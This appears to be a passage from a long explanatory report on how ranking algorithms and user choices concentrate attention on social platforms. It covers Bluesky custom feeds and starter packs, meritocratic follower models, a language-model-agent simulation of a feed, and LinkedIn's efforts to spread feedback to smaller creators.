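Ranking by popularity among followed accounts concentrated impressions almost as much as a popularity list for the whole platform, but in a different way. On the platform-wide list, posts that happened to get early reactions received nearly all the impressions, and about half of all creators got none. Having more connections gave creators no clear advantage, because the list did not depend on who followed whom.

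When the feed was based on follows, every creator got at least some impressions, but the best-connected got far more than the rest. Suppose one creator has 200 followers and another has 20, and 5% of followers react to each new post. The first creator's post soon has ten reactions and the second's has one. Anyone who follows both then sees the first creator's post higher up, so popularity ranking enlarges the early lead that came from having more followers. The extra impressions bring more reactions, which can also lift the post into the 40% of the feed that comes from the whole platform.

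The results from the random network support this explanation. That network had no very popular users to benefit, and the Gini coefficient for the same feed was only 0.43. In the other network, the best-connected creators each gained about 10,000 impressions over the newest-first version, while creators with fewer than 30 connections gained almost none.

The feed that combined several signals was much less concentrated. It scored posts by how recent they were, whether the viewer followed the author, how often the viewer had reacted to that author before, how well the topic matched, and what similar users followed. The score did not include a post's total reactions, although one of the three searches for candidate posts used them. Compared with the newest-first feed of mainly followed accounts, the combined feed spread impressions more evenly across posts but less evenly across creators. A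 creator can accumulate many impressions from posts that each do moderately well, so a platform that measured concentration only across posts would have missed the increase across creators.

Because reactions were random, these differences came entirely from the ranking and the network, which no study of a real platform can guarantee. But the sizes of the effects depend on the assumptions. Morini and colleagues left out resharing and the extra attention people give to posts at the top of a feed, and they kept the follower network fixed. On a real platform, well-connected creators could turn their extra impressions into new followers, who would bring them more suggestions and more early reactions.

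## Identical posts by different authors on Bluesky

Unlike the posts in that simulation, real posts usually differ in quality. But people sometimes publish identical text, and a ranked feed can place the copies far apart. Researchers have used such copies to compare authors on Bluesky, a platform much like X where users can choose among thousands of independently run feeds.

### A marketplace of feeds

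Bluesky began as a project at Twitter in 2019 and now has more than 45 million users. Its default feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Since May 2023, anyone has been able to publish a custom feed, a ranking service that other users can add to their app. *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains that when someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends a request to the feed's server, which returns an ordered list of posts.

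The aim was to replace the "master algorithm" of a single company with a "marketplace of algorithms", as Jay Graber explained for Bluesky in *Algorithmic choice* (2023). *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Tyson and colleagues, 2024) counted 40,398 working feeds in April 2024. Researchers still cite a figure of about 40,000, but it is out of date. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found 97,719 feeds in January 2026, and there are now more than 100,000.

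Bluesky has many feeds, so it is a good place to test whether competition among rankings spreads reach more evenly. Suppose each of ten feeds has a 20% chance of listing a newcomer's post. The chance that at least one lists it is 89% if the feeds choose independently, but 20% if they all follow the same rule.

Bluesky's feeds follow different rules. Many list any post that contains a certain keyword or hashtag, while others accept posts only from approved accounts. One art feed shows only posts by creators with few followers.

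But most feeds have a tiny audience. Bluesky does not publish subscriber numbers, so Zhou and colleagues used each feed's likes as a proxy. Of the 88,302 feeds they analysed, 49,069 had at least one like, and the median among those was three. Only 121 had more than 1,000. A newcomer who gets into a typical feed gains very few potential readers.

The most liked custom feed on Bluesky is For You, which is unrelated to X's feed of the same name. It finds people who liked the same posts as the viewer, then shows what else they liked. It had about 72,000 users in late 2025, according to AT Protocol's *serving the for you feed*, when around a million people a day were liking posts on Bluesky. Its test page includes an optional penalty for popular posts, which divides a post's score by its popularity raised to a chosen power. With a power of 0.5, a post with a score of 10 and a popularity of 100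 drops to 1, while a post with a score of 6 and a popularity of 25 drops to 1.2 and ranks higher.

### Who gets listed when the text is the same

In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) tested whether custom feeds give identical posts the same exposure. From February to April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts in public feeds about every ten minutes. They kept 297,093 complete lists from 1,366 feeds.

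The researchers then looked for posts with exactly the same text by different authors. Each matched set contained copies that could have appeared in the same list at the same moment, were no more than a week old, and differed in age by at most two hours. This produced 64,853 sets from 250 feeds. Like the experiments with identical songs, this comparison holds the content fixed while the outcome varies, but here the authors vary too.

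In 33% of the sets, one copy was in the top 50 and another was not. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten while another was missing from the list.

Wang and Singhal measured each copy's exposure by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by its place in the list. First place scores 1, second place 0.5 and fiftieth place 0.02. A copy that is not on the list scores 0.

An author counted as new to a feed if none of their posts had appeared in it earlier in the data. Within matched sets, being new was associated with a reciprocal rank 0.061 lower, which is about the difference between tenth and twenty-sixth place.

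The 6.1% figure is based on reciprocal rank, which gives first place ten times the weight of tenth. The Reddit users in the earlier experiment chose the top post only about one and a half times as often as a post in the lower half, so new authors did not necessarily lose 6.1% of their readers. The attention they lost depends on how far down the list people read.

In 6,768 sets of identical posts, one author was new to the feed and the other had been listed there before. The new author's copy ranked higher in only 16% of these sets. The new author had more followers in only 746 sets (11%), and still ranked lower in 74% of those. An author's history on the feed therefore predicted exposure better than follower count did, although the two usually went together.

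The result does not depend on any one feed. Wang and Singhal repeated the analysis 250 times, leaving out a different feed each time, and the estimated loss never disappeared. They also considered whether feeds might keep the first copy to arrive and drop the rest, but adjusting for the order of arrival reduced the loss only to 0.049. None of the 304 other features they tested, such as images or the number of hashtags, had a detectable effect.

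Wang and Singhal also found that authors did better the more exposure they had already had on a feed, but this result is less certain. It was statistically significant on its own, but not at the usual 5% level after they corrected for the many tests they had run.

### Why history may not be the cause

Most of the inequality came from whether a copy was on the list. In sets with two copies, the better-placed copy received an average of 66% of the pair's exposure. If one copy gets all the exposure in 33% of sets and the two share it equally in the other 67%, the average is 66.5%, nearly the reported figure. The 33% and 66% figures cover slightly different groups of sets, but they imply that when both copies were on the list, they were usually close together.

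This makes a feed's entry rules a likely explanation. One of the largest news feeds on Bluesky, for example, accepts posts only from news organisations that its creator has checked. If a newspaper posts a headline and an unapproved account copies it, only the newspaper's post can appear, however many followers the other account has. The newspaper will also have appeared on the feed before, while the other account won't have, but the list of approved accounts explains both the earlier appearances and the new one.

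Block lists have a similar effect. Feed creators told Zhou and colleagues that they use block lists against spammers, who often copy other people's text. Some also filter out posts using labels from outside moderation services. Wang and Singhal matched copies by age but not by whether they met a feed's rules, most of which are not public.

Simple keyword rules are a less likely cause, because identical texts contain identical keywords. But a topic feed could check something outside the text, such as the author's profile or the post's language tag.

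The frequent snapshots may also have made an author's history look more important than it was. Suppose a feed lists copy A but not copy B at 10:00, perhaps because B's author is on a block list, and does the same at 10:10. By the second snapshot, A's author has a history on the feed and B's author is still new, so history appears to predict success, although nothing has changed since the first. Wang and Singhal's definition of a new author would allow this, because any earlier listing, apparently even one of the same post, counts as history.

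The kind of text that people duplicate also limits the result. Most of the copies were news and sports headlines, fan hashtags or greetings, and many came from pairs of accounts that regularly post the same things. Readers may reasonably care who a greeting comes from, and may trust a headline more when the newspaper that wrote the article posts it, so identical text is not always equally appealing. Authors' history might also matter more or less for original posts.

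Some feeds could still have a feedback loop, in which each listing brings an author followers and early likes for the next post. Wang and Singhal note that their results resemble such loops, but entry rules would produce much the same association. A feed's operator could distinguish the two explanations by listing a few randomly chosen new authors once, then checking whether their later posts do better than those of new authors who weren't chosen.

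The audit shows that feeds do not treat identical posts alike, even though users have many feeds to choose from. It does not show whether newcomers reach fewer people overall than they would under a single ranking, because an author who is new to one feed may be well established in another, and Wang and Singhal did not add up exposure across feeds or weight feeds by their number of readers.

### Followers still matter

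Even with custom feeds available, users' attention depends heavily on whom they follow. Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026), in *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, analysed 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from February to September 2023. About 62% were on posts by accounts the user already followed, and another 12% were on posts that a followed account had reposted or quoted. Bluesky was then small and invitation-only, so these shares may have changed.

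When users reacted to a post that had not come through someone they followed, 11.9% followed its author within 30 days if they already followed at least one of the author's followers. Otherwise, only 3.3% did. The more followers an author has, the more people follow at least one of them, so this difference probably helps authors who are already well connected.

Follower counts on Bluesky are very unequal. In October 2025, 13.6 million of the 36.4 million accounts in its follower network had no followers, according to *A Blue Start* (Smith, Amburg and colleagues, 2025). Bluesky's own account had 28 million followers, more than 1% of all follows on the platform.

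Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Bluesky*, found that the Gini coefficient for followers rose strongly as new users arrived after the November 2024 US election. Adding many accounts with few followers raises the coefficient by itself, which probably explains part of the rise.

### Starter packs

Bluesky introduced starter packs in June 2024 to help newcomers find people to follow. A starter pack is a list of up to 150 accounts that any user can make and share. Someone who opens it can follow them all with one click. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) calls this a non-algorithmic form of recommendation, because people choose the accounts.

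Bluesky does not record who uses a starter pack, but following everyone in a pack at once leaves a recognisable burst of follows. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (Balduf, Sokoto et al., 2025) matched each burst to the pack whose members it most resembled. It attributed about 309 million follows to starter packs by the end of 2024, a fifth of all follows on the platform. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses people who followed only a few accounts from a pack.

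Only about 6% of users were in any starter pack at the end of 2024, and the top 20% of packs produced 97% of the follows. Accounts that appeared in many packs were already more popular than others before packs existed, and their lead grew afterwards. Balduf and colleagues see this as evidence of a rich-get-richer effect.

This can happen without anyone deliberately favouring famous accounts. Bluesky offers a button that fills a new pack with up to 50 accounts and feeds that its creator already follows. An account with more followers is on more of the follow lists it draws from, much as it was more likely to appear in Twitter's friend-of-friend suggestions. Smith and colleagues found Bluesky's own account in 48% of all packs, and four others in more than 10% each.

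Within a single starter pack, however, following everyone at once spreads attention among the members. Suppose a pack contains one account with 100,000 followers and 49 accounts with 200 each, and 1,000 new people follow the whole list. The large account grows by 1%, while each small account grows to six times its former size. If the newcomers had followed only the names they recognised, most of the gain could have gone to the large account. Starter packs can therefore narrow the gaps among their members while leaving everyone else further behind.

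To estimate how much members gained, Balduf and colleagues compared them with accounts outside the packs that had similar numbers of followers, posts and likes. Members received 39% more new followers than the comparison group in the first week after joining a pack, and 85% more after four weeks.

Some of that difference may reflect fame that isn't recorded in Bluesky's data. A journalist with half a million followers on X might have only 500 in her first week on Bluesky. People making starter packs would be quick to add her, but she would probably have grown faster than other accounts of that size even without the packs. Balduf and colleagues calculated that their result would hold even if hidden differences made one of two matched accounts three times as likely as the other to be in a pack. For well-known people arriving from X, the difference in likelihood could easily be larger.

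## Simulated platforms and the case for user choice

Starter packs helped popular accounts on Bluesky even though people, rather than ranking software, chose whom to include. Users' choices alone might be enough to concentrate attention. If most people agree about who is worth following, the best-liked accounts will collect most of the followers under any feed, and ranking will only help users find them sooner.

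Pagan, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *A meritocratic network formation model for the rise of social media influencers*, worked out the limits of this argument. In their model, all users are interested in the same topic and agree on which creators are better. Users start out following nobody and never unfollow anyone. At each step, every user comes across one creator at random and follows that creator only if they are better than everyone the user already follows.

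### Why audiences fall off so steeply

Every user eventually comes across the best creator and has no reason not to follow her, so she ends up with all users as followers. The second-best creator loses everyone who met the best one first. A user is equally likely to meet either of them first, so the second-best gets half of all users. The third-best gets only the users who met her before the top two, which is a third. Meeting worse creators beforehand makes no difference, because the user would still follow a better one.

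| Creator's rank | Creators the user must not have met yet | Chance of gaining the user | Followers among 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100% | 10,000 |
| 2 | The best | 50% | 5,000 |
| 3 | The best two | 33% | 3,333 |
| 10 | The best nine | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | The best 99 | 1% | 100 |

This pattern, in which the creator ranked i gets an audience 1/i the size of the leader's, is called Zipf's law. It arose without any software ranking or users copying one another. In a community with 1,000 creators, the top 1% would have 39% of all follows, and the Gini coefficient would be 0.73.

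A creator's follower count depends on her quality rank, not on how much better she is than the next creator. The best creator gets twice as many followers as the second-best even if she is only slightly better, as long as everyone notices the difference. Picky users can therefore magnify small differences in appeal, much as a sorted feed does.

The result depends heavily on how many people share the same taste. With 100 million creators competing in a single community, the top 1% would have about 76% of all follows, but only 39% if the same creators were split evenly among 100,000 separate communities. The 76% figure is close to the 77% of in-network views that the top 1% had on Twitter in August 2021, but the match is probably a coincidence, because real users disagree about what is good and care about different topics. Still, the model shows that users' choices could produce a large part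 of the concentration on a real platform.

### How well the model fits real followers

To check whether people look for better and better accounts, Pagan and colleagues reconstructed the order in which 6,474 scientists who study networks had followed one another on Twitter, using follower counts as a stand-in for quality. For the typical scientist, about 44% of new follows went to someone less popular than the median of the people they already followed. This figure would be 50% if the order were random and 0% under the model's rule. The scientists tended to move towards more popular colleagues, but only slightly.

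The model did better on Twitch, a live-video platform. During a week in September 2020, the researchers found 305 people streaming chess and 358 streaming poker, with about 700,000 followers for each game. The model predicts that an audience halves each time the rank number doubles. Among the 15 most followed streamers, the fitted lines showed audiences falling to 49% of their size with each doubling in chess and 51% in poker.

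The fit is good, but it doesn't show that quality was the cause. The researchers ranked streamers by follower count and did not measure quality separately. Preferential attachment gives nearly the same pattern when only a few new followers choose at random. Pagan and colleagues reply that an ordinary power law would be less regular at the top, where their model predicts halves and thirds, but that difference is hard to detect with only 15 streamers per game.

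Wenjun Mei, one of the researchers, later took part in a study that found clear differences between the model's predictions and real follower counts. In *Meritocracy versus Matthew-effect*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) limited how many accounts each user could follow, then compared following by quality with following by popularity. Following by quality produced the higher Gini coefficient. They also found that follower counts on the Chinese video site Bilibili were more unequal than numbers of friends in Facebook networks at four American universities.

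Neither comparison is quite fair to the rich-get-richer explanation. In the popularity model, every account starts at the same moment with the same weight, which removes the advantage of joining early. Facebook friendships need both people's consent and mostly link people who know each other, which limits how many anyone can have. Still, the work of Xu and colleagues is a useful warning that a platform can be unequal even when people choose purely on merit.

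### When recommendations favour popular creators

Pagan and colleagues also tested recommendations that favored popular creators. In half of all meetings, a creator's chance of appearing was proportional to their follower count. Some weaker creators gained an early lead by luck, but it soon faded because users still would not follow anyone worse than the creators they already followed. Averaged over 1,000 runs, audience size declined with rank in the same way as before.

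But an average over many runs can hide a lot of bad luck in each one. In Music Lab, for instance, the winning song varied from one group to another. Ionescu, Hannák and Pagan (2023), in *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers*, therefore asked how often the best creator wins in a single run. They kept the rule that users follow only better creators, and made each creator's chance of being recommended proportional to

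(1 + number of followers)^α

With α = 0, every creator is equally likely to appear. With α = 1, visibility is roughly proportional to popularity. As α approaches infinity, the platform recommends only the most followed creator.

For any finite α, the best creator always wins in the end, because every user has some chance of seeing her and everyone who sees her follows her. If the platform recommends only the leader, the best creator wins in one run out of n, where n is the number of creators.

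Suppose there are 100 creators and a very large number of users. In the first round nobody has any followers, so the platform recommends creators at random and each gets about 1% of users. One creator will be slightly ahead by chance, say the 40th-best. In the second round, the platform recommends this creator to everyone. The 39% of users who already follow someone better decline and the rest accept, so the 40th-best creator ends up with 61% of users, and follower counts don't change after that. The best creator stays at 1%, although every user would have followed her if the platform had shown her to them.

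Quality still helps on average in this extreme case, because a better creator gains more from being the lucky leader. With 100 creators, the best creator's audience averages about 2% of users over many runs, compared with 1% for the worst. Pagan and colleagues could therefore be right that better creators do better on average, even though almost every individual run is unfair to the best creator.

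The guarantee for finite α can also take a very long time to be fulfilled. Suppose all 10,000 users follow one creator, and the only other creator is better but has no followers yet. With α = 1, her chance of appearing in any one recommendation is about 1 in 10,000, so about one user sees her per round. Each new follower makes her more visible, and she soon catches up. With α = 2, the chance is about 1 in 100 million, so she waits 10,000 rounds on average before anyone sees her, or about 27 years at one recommendation per user per day.

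Ionescu and colleagues simulated 100 creators and 10,000 users to study outcomes within a limited time. They called an outcome fair to a creator if she ranked at least as high by followers as by quality. With α = 1, many creators had only about an even chance of a fair outcome after 1,000 rounds. This is a strict test, since a creator who ranks 50th by quality and 51st by followers fails it. Even with random recommendations, the creators in those two places should differ by only about four followers out of 200 once everyone has found the best creator.

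Weakening the popularity bias made outcomes fairer for most of the better creators. But users found good creators fastest when α was around 1, because popularity was a useful sign of quality. Ionescu and colleagues conclude that platforms may have little incentive to show unpopular creators more often. Recommending mostly creators with few followers also backfired, because it kept hiding good creators as they became popular.

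### Five hundred language-model users

Real users don't all agree on which creators are best and can't rank them perfectly. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) replaced the fixed rule with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and simulated 500 users. Each user had a persona based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The survey supplied details such as age, education, religion and party, and a language model added an occupation and hobbies.

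A run lasted 10,000 steps, so each user had about 20 turns. At each step, one randomly chosen user could post about one of ten news headlines or repost something from their timeline, and could also follow other users. The model GPT-4o-mini made these decisions after reading the user's biography and the available posts.

Over five runs, the average Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts. These results hardly varied between runs, although the most popular users may have been different each time.

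Larooij and Törnberg conclude that unequal attention can arise without recommendation algorithms or any attempt to maximise engagement. They trace it to a feedback loop in which reposts show an author's work to new people, some of whom follow the author and repost the next post. News coverage widely repeated this conclusion. PPC Land's *Social media platform interventions fail to address core structural problems researchers find* quotes Törnberg as saying "we didn't need to put any algorithms in".

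### The algorithm in the baseline

The baseline simulation included a simple ranking algorithm. Each timeline had five posts from accounts the user followed and five out-of-network posts that the software selected for high engagement, favouring those with more reposts. Larooij and Törnberg describe this selection as a stand-in for algorithmic amplification. PPC Land reports that the simulation had no algorithms, but the same article mentions the five high-engagement posts.

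Larooij and Törnberg tested how much those five posts mattered by replacing them with the newest out-of-network posts. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, and the largest following fell from 203 users to 56. The average number of followers stayed at 6.9, so users followed as many accounts as before but spread their follows more widely. Larooij and Törnberg explain that chronological order breaks the loop between a post's visibility and its popularity.

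Some inequality would remain even if users made every choice at random. With an average of 6.9 followers per user, chance alone would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.21. With an average of 1.1 reposts per post, it would give about 0.50, because many posts would get none.

| | Random choices | Newest out-of-network posts | High-engagement out-of-network posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient for followers | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
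| Gini coefficient for reposts | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

Relative to this starting point, choosing out-of-network posts by engagement accounts for about half of the extra inequality in both rows. This estimate is rough because the causes can interact and Gini coefficients don't add up. But it is enough to reject the claim that the simulation produced its results without an algorithm. A fairer summary is that ranking accounted for much of the extra inequality, but substantial inequality remained without it.

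The remaining inequality could arise even if all accounts were equally appealing. Suppose 500 identical accounts gained an average of 6.9 followers each through Pólya's urn, with each account's chance of gaining the next follower proportional to its current followers plus one. The Gini coefficient would be about 0.53, almost exactly what the chronological version produced. Reposts by followed accounts could create this kind of feedback without any ranking, as Larooij and Törnberg suggest. Their simulated users might also have agreed on which posts were better. Rerunning the simulation with the same personas would help separate the two explanations.

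The simulation's software favoured posts with many reposts from anyone, much like the popularity lists in the earlier experiments, whereas X personalises its ranking. The simulated effect of ranking is therefore also not an estimate of the effect on X.

### Other changes to the feed

Larooij and Törnberg tested five more changes. They made each one more extreme than a company probably would, so they regard the effects as upper limits. The table gives averages over five runs.

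| Change | Largest following | Most reposts of one post | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | – |
| Newest out-of-network posts | 56 | 57 | Much lower |
| Favouring posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | Lower |
| Hiding repost and follower counts | 190 | 169 | Little change |
| Favouring posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Hiding biographies | 192 | 200 | Slightly higher |
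| Favouring constructive posts | 168 | 180 | Slightly higher |

Favouring posts with few reposts worked directly against popularity, but it helped less than chronological order, possibly because chronological order limits how long a post can collect attention. Nearly half of all turns produced a new post, so a post would stay among the five newest for only about ten turns and have little time to build on early attention.

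Hiding follower counts made simulated users more willing to follow and repost, but hardly changed how unequal the results were. This is a little surprising, because the language models' stated reasons for their decisions often included follower counts. It suggests that the counts had more effect on whether simulated users followed someone than on which accounts became most popular.

Larooij and Törnberg favoured constructive posts by using software that scores text for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. This weakened the link between partisanship and attention but concentrated attention on a small set of high-scoring posts. The most-followed account had fewer followers, yet the Gini coefficient rose slightly. Both can happen if the leading account loses some followers while many of the least-followed users lose most of theirs.

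The effect of ranking posts by quality may depend on how followers are distributed among users. In the simulations in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026), feeds ordered by quality were among the most unequal when all users had the same number of connections, but among the most equal when a few users had far more followers than everyone else. A likely reason is that, in the second case, good posts by little-known users can displace weaker posts by well-connected ones. When users are equally connected, no one has a follower advantage to offset, so ranking by quality only adds inequality.

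In the baseline of Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, more partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.09. Chronological order had the unwelcome side effect of strengthening both correlations. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more when the posts around them are not selected for engagement.

Part of the increase could also be arithmetic. A correlation depends on how large the effect of partisanship is relative to all the other variation in follower counts. If strong partisans average two more followers than moderates, that difference produces a weaker correlation when some accounts have 200 followers than when none has more than 56. The correlation can therefore rise even if partisans gain no additional followers.

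### How far to trust simulated users

Language models can write plausible posts without behaving like people in other ways. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that their simulated users may have built-in biases and are hard to check against real data. They say they wanted to find a mechanism that could produce familiar problems, not to copy a real platform. They repeated the baseline with two other language models, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, and found the same general patterns. They call their findings a starting point for further research.

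Several mechanisms can produce a familiar skew, so the skew is weak evidence for any one of them. The other language models may also share GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses, because all three learned from large collections of human writing.

One such weakness may be how strongly the models respond to a post's position. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users, also run on GPT-4o-mini, feeds of 40 posts written by real people on X. When the researchers inserted two news posts at random places, users reacted to news about 0.23 times per round. When they put the same two posts first and third, users reacted 1.62 times per round, seven times as often. The Reddit users in the earlier experiment responded far less to position, but their list was also much shorter.

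Li and colleagues compared part of their simulation with an experiment on real people and found effects in the same direction and of similar strength. But the comparison covered only adding news to a feed, not moving it to the top. If GPT-4o-mini gives too much weight to whatever comes first, Larooij and Törnberg's results could depend on how their software ordered the ten posts.

Li and colleagues also cite evidence that language models give less varied answers than people do. Five hundred personas that all run on one language model may therefore agree with each other more than 500 people would and repost the same few posts, which could make attention look too concentrated. Agreement had a similar effect in the model by Pagan and colleagues, where the steep fall in audiences came from everyone agreeing on who was best.

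The wording of the personas also matters. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) describes a similar Twitter-like simulation in which only the text of the personas changed, while the feed, the possible actions and the starting network stayed the same. It presents the way researchers construct personas as a driver of polarization. This casts more doubt on the findings about partisanship than on those about concentration. But users in that simulation decided whether to follow someone after reposting them, so personas that change what users repost could also change who becomes popular.

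The small, closed population is a separate problem. Nobody joined or left during a run, so no account could benefit from having arrived years before the others. The top 1% was only five users. Each run took several hours of computing, which limited how many variations Larooij and Törnberg could try.

Their software also picked users at random to take a turn, so everyone had about the same number of chances to post. On real platforms, prolific accounts fill much of a chronological feed, so the Gini coefficient of 0.51 could be too low for a real chronological feed, even if the simulated users chose exactly as people do.

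## How LinkedIn and X tried to give smaller accounts more reach

On Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform, favouring posts with few reposts made attention less concentrated. LinkedIn and X have tried milder versions of this idea on real users. LinkedIn changed its ranking in 2018 after noticing that most members were getting fewer reactions while its top creators got more, and X added its own rules in 2026. Both companies also had commercial motives, since a platform funded by advertising can gain from either concentrating attention or spreading it, depending on how creators respond to being seen.

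### Paying creators with attention

In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2025) work out when concentrating attention is profitable for a platform. In their model, the platform wants people to look at as many ads as possible. Viewers leave if the feed isn't worth their time, so the platform needs good posts, and creators make good posts only if enough people will see them. Each creator covers one topic, and each viewer cares about one topic. The quality of a post is the creator's ability multiplied by their effort, so the same effort improves a post more when the creator has more ability.

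The most profitable arrangement gives the least able creators no audience. Creators of medium ability reach only people interested in their topic. The most able creators, especially those who cover popular topics, reach everyone, including people who aren't interested in their topic.

A platform can gain advertisement views by deliberately showing some people posts that bore them. Suppose there are 1,000 football fans and 100 chess fans, and a football creator will make an excellent video only if 1,100 people see it. If the platform shows it to everybody, the chess fans spend time on a video that bores them and each watches one fewer advertisement, for a loss of 100 views. But the better video persuades each football fan to watch one more, for a gain of 1,000, so the platform comes out 900 views ahead.

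The platform could pay the creator money instead. Suppose it earns one cent from each advertisement view, and the creator values a view at half a cent. Then 50 cents would compensate the creator for losing the views of the 100 chess fans, and the platform could show those fans advertisements worth a dollar. Chen and colleagues find that payments remove irrelevant posts from the feed entirely if and only if attention is worth sufficiently more to advertisers than to creators.

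Chen and colleagues model a single platform that knows everybody's ability and interests perfectly. Real platforms have to show an unknown creator's posts to somebody before they can tell whether the creator is any good, and the model leaves this stage out. The result therefore explains why a platform might want a few creators to go viral, but not how it should treat newcomers. It also isn't evidence that any particular company ranks posts this way.

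### How people respond to more engagement

The commercial case for spreading attention is that people who get reactions come back and post more. LinkedIn's engineers reported that members who received at least ten likes on a post were 17% more likely to post again the following week than members who received no feedback, according to Social Media Today's *Have you been seeing more interaction with your LinkedIn updates of late?* We can't tell from this comparison whether the likes were the reason, because someone who is good at LinkedIn or needs customers will probably get more likes and post more often anyway.

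*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) provides better evidence, from an older experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter raised the relevance scores of posts by a randomly chosen group, so that more people saw and reacted to them. The researchers then tracked all the users' behaviour for another two weeks.

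For each additional reaction received, the average user spent about 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over those two weeks. Most people hardly changed their behaviour, but the most responsive 1% each spent at least 2.12 more minutes per reaction, about 19 times as much as the median user. Users also posted more and gave more reactions to other people, and the relative increase was larger for posting.

A platform that wants more activity therefore has a reason to shift reactions towards the people who respond to them. If it moves one like from a typical user to someone in the top 1%, it loses about seven seconds of activity and gains over two minutes, with the same total number of likes.

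The most responsive users tended to have more followers than others, follow more accounts and have older accounts, but use Twitter less regularly, so they aren't necessarily the people without an audience. Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimated that targeting the most responsive 1% would increase total time on the platform more than targeting the least active 1%. A company could follow this advice and leave attention as concentrated as before, or more so. LinkedIn has worked on helping creators who will post more and, as a separate goal, on helping creators whom nobody sees.

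### LinkedIn's value for a reaction

By 2018 the number of likes, comments and reshares on LinkedIn was growing by more than 50% a year. In a passage quoted by Social Media Today, the company wrote that it was in danger of creating an economy in which the top 1% of "power users" received all the gains, while most creators who got little feedback were getting less than ever. The number of creators who got no feedback was rising, according to Packt's *Creator-Side Optimization* (2018). The old ranking was based on the reasonable guess that a viewer would enjoy a post many others had enjoyed. It didn't factor in what the viewer's reaction would mean to the author.

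LinkedIn added a term for exactly that. For each viewer and post, it estimated how much the author would appreciate feedback from this viewer, and used the estimate in ranking. The arithmetic below uses an invented formula, since LinkedIn's own weights aren't public, but it shows how such a term can work:

score = p + 0.5 × p × v

Here p is the chance that the viewer likes the post, and v is the value of that like to the author. In this example, v is 1 for the first like, 1/2 for the second and 1/1,000 for the thousandth.

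Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a famous executive's post, which has 999 likes, and an 8% chance of liking a former colleague's post, which has none.

| Post | Chance of a like | Value of the next like | Added points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's | 10% | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.10005 |
| Former colleague's | 8% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The added term moves the colleague's post ahead of the executive's. But if the viewer had only a 5% chance of liking the colleague's post, its score would be 0.075 and the executive's post would stay ahead. At this weight, a post without likes can overtake the executive's only if the viewer is at least two thirds as likely to like it as to like the executive's.

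The bonus shrinks when the viewer is unlikely to react, because the author gets no benefit from being shown to people who scroll past. A flat bonus for having few followers would lift dull posts as much as good ones. Packt reports that LinkedIn also considered the quality of posts, to avoid filling feeds with spam.

The change shifted about 8% of the feedback received by the top 0.1% of creators to the bottom 98%. Packt also reports that 5% more creators returned to post.

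The 8% shift could matter to many people while having little effect on the top 0.1%'s share of all feedback. For every creator in the top 0.1%, there are 980 in the bottom 98%. If the one at the top had been getting 10,000 reactions a month, he would lose 800 and still have 9,200, and the other 980 would gain an average of about 0.8 each. For somebody used to two reactions a month, that is 40% more.

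LinkedIn responded to concerns about its top creators by saying that they were still better off than a year earlier. This is plausible because total feedback on the site was growing by more than 50%, and a creator whose feedback had previously grown by about 9% would still be ahead after an 8% loss.

The company had expected viewers to react less overall and was surprised that they didn't. It explained the result by saying that members like seeing more from people they know. This may be the main reason the change worked, and it limits what other platforms can learn from it. Many posts with few likes on LinkedIn come from colleagues and old classmates. There is less reason to expect viewers to be pleased on a platform where showing fewer celebrity posts means showing more posts from strangers.

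A value such as 1/2 for the second like is only a rule of thumb. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a model LinkedIn used to estimate how sensitive each creator was to feedback. Suppose one member has a 20% chance of posting next week after no likes and a 40% chance after three, while another has a 90% chance either way. The model should favour the first, even if both have equally small audiences. Nobody can observe what the same person would have done with a different number of likes, so the model has to estimate this by comparing people. LinkedIn reported that the system benefited hundreds of thousands of creators without harming viewers' experience.

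In 2019, LinkedIn still described its approach as a way to give more attention to creators with smaller audiences, according to MarTech's *LinkedIn lifts the hood on its news feed algorithm*. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its Feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* explains that the company has since replaced the software behind its feed. The figures from 2018 therefore describe a system that no longer exists.

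### Why boosting some creators gives a misleading answer

Giving a bonus to a random half of creators and comparing them with the rest produces a wrong estimate of the bonus's effect. The total amount of attention is fixed, so any attention the first half gains comes from the other half.

Suppose ten equally good creators share 1,000 views, 100 each. A platform boosts five of them, who rise to 120 views while the other five fall to 80. A test comparing the two groups would find that boosted creators get 50% more views, but their views rose only 20%, and those extra views came from the comparison group. If the platform then boosts all ten, the order of posts is the same as when it boosted nobody, and everyone is back at 100 views. Mummalaneni and colleagues note that, for this reason, their own experiment cannot show what would happen if Twitter boosted everyone.

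Researchers call this interference because the treatment of one group changes the outcome for the other. It distorts the estimate of how people respond to each reaction less. If the boosted creators get 12 likes each and the others get 8, and the boosted creators then spend 32 seconds longer on the site than the others, the effect is 8 seconds per like, whether or not the boost took likes away from the other group.

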